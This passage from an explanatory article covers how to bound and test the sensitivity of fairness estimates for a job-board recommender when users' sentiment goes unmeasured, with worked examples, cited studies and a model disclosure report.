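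Several wide ranges can also combine into a narrow one. In Manski's example, data from three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If the chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie between 50% and 60%. A platform could make a similar assumption credible by randomly choosing whether to contact each user by email, phone or pop-up, which would make the three groups of users alike. The contact method must also not affect people's answers, which is less certain when one method involves talking to a stranger.

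A comparison between two rankers can be much more precise than the separate estimates suggest. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) notes that two distributions can sometimes be compared even when the bounds on each are wide. Suppose 30% of users never answer surveys, and 90% of those users would see the same jobs under either ranker. Their satisfaction would be the same under both, so only the remaining nonrespondents, 3% of all users, can affect the comparison. The missing answers leave the satisfaction rate under each ranker uncertain by 30 percentage points, but they can shift the difference between the rankers by at most 3 points in either direction.

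A platform can also make a reasonable choice while the range is still wide. Manski favors *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible loss, compared with the best choice in hindsight, is smallest. Suppose satisfaction is between 55% and 65% with the current ranker and between 50% and 75% with a new one. Keeping the current ranker could cost up to 20 points, and switching could cost up to 15. If the platform can split its users, the rule gives the new ranker a share of

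20 / (20 + 15) = 57%

and the largest possible loss falls to about 8.6 points. This is a good way to limit damage to the average, but someone who gets the worse ranker still bears the full loss.

Cochran's objection holds, though, when only a few percent of people answer a survey. The worst-case range is then mainly useful as a warning that any conclusion depends almost entirely on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

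### How much sentiment would reverse a gap

An evaluator with no survey at all can work backwards from a conclusion. Suppose the logs put older users 0.05 ahead of younger users in utility. With older users as group 1, the formula derived earlier gives

true gap = 0.05 + β₁S₁ − β₀S₀

A *tipping-point analysis* finds the values of β and S at which older users would no longer be ahead. Sentiment in the table is on a scale from −1 to 1.

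| If both groups have the same | the gap reverses when |
|---|---|
| weight of 0.25 | older users' sentiment is lower by more than 0.20 |
| weight of 0.5 | older users' sentiment is lower by more than 0.10 |
| weight of 1.0 | older users' sentiment is lower by more than 0.05 |
| average sentiment of −0.1 | older users' weight is higher by more than 0.50 |
| average sentiment of −0.2 | older users' weight is higher by more than 0.25 |
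| average sentiment of −0.5 | older users' weight is higher by more than 0.10 |

If average sentiment is zero in both groups, no difference in weight can reverse the gap. If average sentiment is positive, the gap reverses when older users care sufficiently less than the other group.

Two small differences between groups can together reverse the sign of a gap, even when neither would do so alone. Suppose younger users have a weight of 0.4 and average sentiment of −0.1, while older users have 0.5 and −0.2. Older users are then truly behind by 0.01. If the groups differed only in weight, older users would be ahead by 0.04, and if they differed only in sentiment, by 0.01. An evaluator who tests one difference at a time would wrongly conclude that the result holds.

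If encouraged counts as 1 and discouraged as −1, the paid survey's 6-point difference in the share of encouraged users is a difference of 0.12 in average sentiment. With a shared weight of 0.5, that subtracts 0.06 from the gap and puts older users 0.01 behind. They stay ahead only if the shared weight is below about 0.42. We therefore can't conclude from the logs that the job board serves older users better.

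The estimated gap also has sampling error. If the estimate is 0.05 with a margin of error of 0.02, the evaluator should repeat the calculation for a gap of 0.03. With a weight of 0.5, a difference in sentiment of just over 0.06 would then be enough to reverse the gap.

### When the weights come from a regression

If a platform estimates the value of a click from users' reports but leaves out sentiment, the resulting weight is off by βδ, as explained earlier. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, describe this kind of bias as the omitted variable's impact times its imbalance. Their example is a study in Darfur, where people injured in attacks scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of support for peace. People in village centers may have been injured more often and also had different attitudes. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the center,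 living there would have to raise support by about 0.4 to explain the whole result. Someone who knows the villages can judge whether that is plausible.

Impact and imbalance are harder to judge for something like sentiment, which has no natural unit. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite the bias in terms of explained variation. Let a be the share of the remaining variation in reported value that sentiment explains, and c the share of the remaining variation in clicks. Then

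|bias| = √( a·c / (1 − c) ) × (spread of reported value / spread of clicks)

where "remaining" and "spread" refer to what is left after accounting for the other variables in the regression. Setting a and c equal gives the *robustness value*, the share of both that an omitted variable would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero:

RV = ½ ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² )

Here f is the estimate's t-statistic divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom, which is close to the number of answers. Suppose 10,000 answers give the weight on a click a t-statistic of 5, which is highly significant. Then f is 0.05 and the robustness value is 4.9%, so a fairly weak omitted variable could account for the entire weight. A million answers would raise the t-statistic to about 50 but leave f and the robustness value the same.

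Whether sentiment is that strong is a matter of judgment. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing the omitted variable with a recorded one, for example by asking whether sentiment could explain more of the variation in clicks than salary does. They also show that the usual informal comparison can mislead, and provide a formal one. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that robustness measures usually require a direct judgment about how large a bias is plausible. Unlike researchers studying past events, a platform can ask a few hundred users about their feelings and estimate a and c.

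*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) shows that when the regression compares groups of users and each user appears in many rows, the robustness value no longer represents a variable equally related to group and outcome. A trait that stays the same for each user can't explain why that user liked one job and disliked the next. If only 10% of the variation in outcomes is between users, a trait that explains 5% of the total accounts for half of what such a trait could explain. A robustness value of 5% therefore requires a much stronger trait than it seems to.

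### When the labels are wrong

Many fairness measures compare a model's predictions with logged outcomes, so errors in those outcomes can create or hide a gap between groups. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, studied this in criminal justice, where risk scores are supposed to predict new offenses but the data contain only new arrests. They calculated how unfair a score could be if a given share of people had committed offenses that nobody recorded.

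The same calculation works for a recommender that treats clicks as a sign of interest. Here are invented results for 1,000 recommendations to older users:

| | Model predicted interest | Model predicted no interest |
|---|---|---|
| User clicked | 200 | 100 |
| User didn't click | 100 | 600 |

The model missed 100 of the 300 recommendations that drew clicks, a miss rate of 33%. Now suppose that users were interested in h more recommendations but didn't click. If the model predicted interest in all of these, the true miss rate is at its lowest, and if it predicted interest in none, it is at its highest:

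100 / (300 + h) ≤ true miss rate ≤ (100 + h) / (300 + h)

If younger users click on everything that interests them and their miss rate is 38%, the model appears to serve older users better, since their measured miss rate is 33%. As few as 23 hidden cases of interest among older users, 2.3% of the recommendations, would reverse that comparison if the model missed all of them. If the model recognized hidden interest as often as visible interest, older users' miss rate would stay at 33% however many hidden cases there were.

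Fogliato and colleagues used their bounds to revisit a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for White ones. Some people attributed the gap to a difference in reoffending rates. The researchers assumed that the two groups actually reoffended at the same rate and that 12% of White defendants had committed new offenses without being arrested. For most ways of dividing these hidden offenders between high and low scores, the disparities were larger than in the original data.

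To simplify the math, Fogliato and colleagues assume that errors go only one way, so nobody is arrested without having offended. The equivalent assumption for a recommender, that people value everything they click on, is clearly false. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) provides software that lets an evaluator change such assumptions and recalculate the bounds. The paper also examines 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research. Every dataset had at least one of three problems, and about 60% had all three: inaccurate outcomes, missing people, or other decisions by the same institution that affected the outcome.

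In one of these datasets, a fairness result became meaningless when up to 5% of outcomes could be wrong and 5% of the population could be missing, because the worst-case difference in error rates between groups reached the largest possible value. Measures that depend more on outcomes were generally more fragile. *Demographic parity*, which compares only how often the model makes a positive prediction in each group, was the most robust. It is robust because it ignores outcomes, so it can't show whether users were glad to see their recommendations.

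*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) extends these methods to measures of how a decision would have changed if the person had belonged to another group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends them to the best achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness when some outcomes are missing. To judge whether an algorithm is among the best, an evaluator has to make the same assumption about the missing outcomes for that algorithm and its rivals, because comparing one algorithm's best case with another's worst case would exaggerate the uncertainty.

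Bounds can also give false confidence if the assumptions behind them are unrealistic. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding others to see which ones affect the result most.

### What to put in a report

A useful report lets readers redo the reasoning with their own assumptions. Here is what the job board could publish:

| Item | Job board's entry |
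|---|---|
| Outcome left out | Whether recommendations leave users encouraged or discouraged about their search |
| Reason | The same logged behavior can follow either feeling |
| Evidence on its weight, by group | In 20 interviews per group, older users brought up discouragement more often. The interviews give no numerical weight, so the calculations try 0.25 to 1.0 for both groups |
| Proxy used | Taps on "not interested", which the board hasn't tested for equal meaning across age groups |
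| Response rates, by group | Paid survey: 70% of older and 70% of younger users |
| Bounds on the gap in encouragement | Older users between 34 points behind and 26 ahead with no assumption, and between 12 behind and level if silent users are within 10 points of respondents |
| Finding that would change the conclusion | Older users lead by 0.05 in the logs. At a weight of 0.5, this lead disappears if the share who feel encouraged is 5 points lower among older users. The survey estimates 6 points |

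The job board should decide on the last entry before it runs the survey. Otherwise, a team that wants to report a lead for older users could look at the 6 points and then find reasons to prefer a weight of 0.25.

Readers might also dispute the choice to try the same weight for both groups, since the interviews suggest that older users care more. The board could add a calculation with different weights, but the result would depend on where the board set zero sentiment.

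### Acting without a measurement

A platform can start improving its recommendations before it has a good measure by doing user research split by group, as Hsu and colleagues recommend. They add that their utility model can help estimate the benefit of such research. In the earlier example with two jobs, discovering how much group 1 cared about sentiment would have been worth up to 0.42 per recommendation to that group. Interviews can also reveal outcomes that the methods above would miss because nobody had thought to list them.

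Controls let people act on their preferences without the platform having to know β or S. For example, a job seeker who finds unpaid internships demoralizing could block them. Controls help only the people who find and use them, though. If younger users adjust their settings more often, controls could widen the gap between age groups, so the default still matters.

Varied recommendations protect people who never change the settings. In the two-job example, a platform that alternated between the jobs would give both groups a utility of 0.61, instead of 0.67 for group 0 and 0.40 for group 1, without knowing which users cared about sentiment. The tie is a coincidence, but variety generally makes it less likely that one group gets only recommendations that suit someone else. It also spreads the risk within each person's feed, which splitting users between two rankers would not do.

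Some evidence from social media suggests that variety need not spoil people's experience. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week study on Bluesky around the 2024 US presidential election. Engagement-based algorithms amplified contentious content, while a diversified algorithm and a chronological feed showed people less of it and fostered a positive experience. Political posts are quite different from job postings, though, and a job seeker with narrow qualifications may have little use for variety.

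### What outside proposals and regulators ask for

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, which a group of researchers and technologists published in March 2025, asks platforms to aim for long-term user value. Among other things, it wants them to

- disclose their input data, the weights in their ranking formulas, and the metrics they use for long-term value and for judging product teams
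- let users choose between recommenders and set preferences about what to see or block
- run experiments that exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit to independent audits
- measure the total harm to at-risk populations and publish the results.

Disclosing the ranking weights would show outsiders how much a platform values a click relative to an application, but not how much users do. The long experiments would reveal effects on sentiment only if the platform also surveyed the users in them. The institute's two-page summary brief, *Better Feeds* (2025), says that platforms need data other than engagement, such as surveys, to learn what people value. But the guidance doesn't list response rates or bounds as things to disclose, so a platform could comply by publishing a satisfaction score based on 2% of its users. The item on at-risk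 populations comes closest to requiring results by group, but a group can benefit much less from a service than others without being at risk of harm.

European rules require large platforms to assess the risks of their services. The institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* links engagement-based design to threats to fundamental rights, illegal content, problematic overuse and other harms to minors. A gap in satisfaction between older and younger job seekers would fit best under fundamental rights, but only if the platform treated the gap as discrimination.

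Before the first assessments were due in August 2023, Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech's *Fixing Recommender Systems* pointed out that the European Commission had not issued official guidelines on their scope, structure or format, so each platform had to decide what "systemic risks" meant. One platform could then report on satisfaction by age group while another counted only complaints, and nobody could compare the two.
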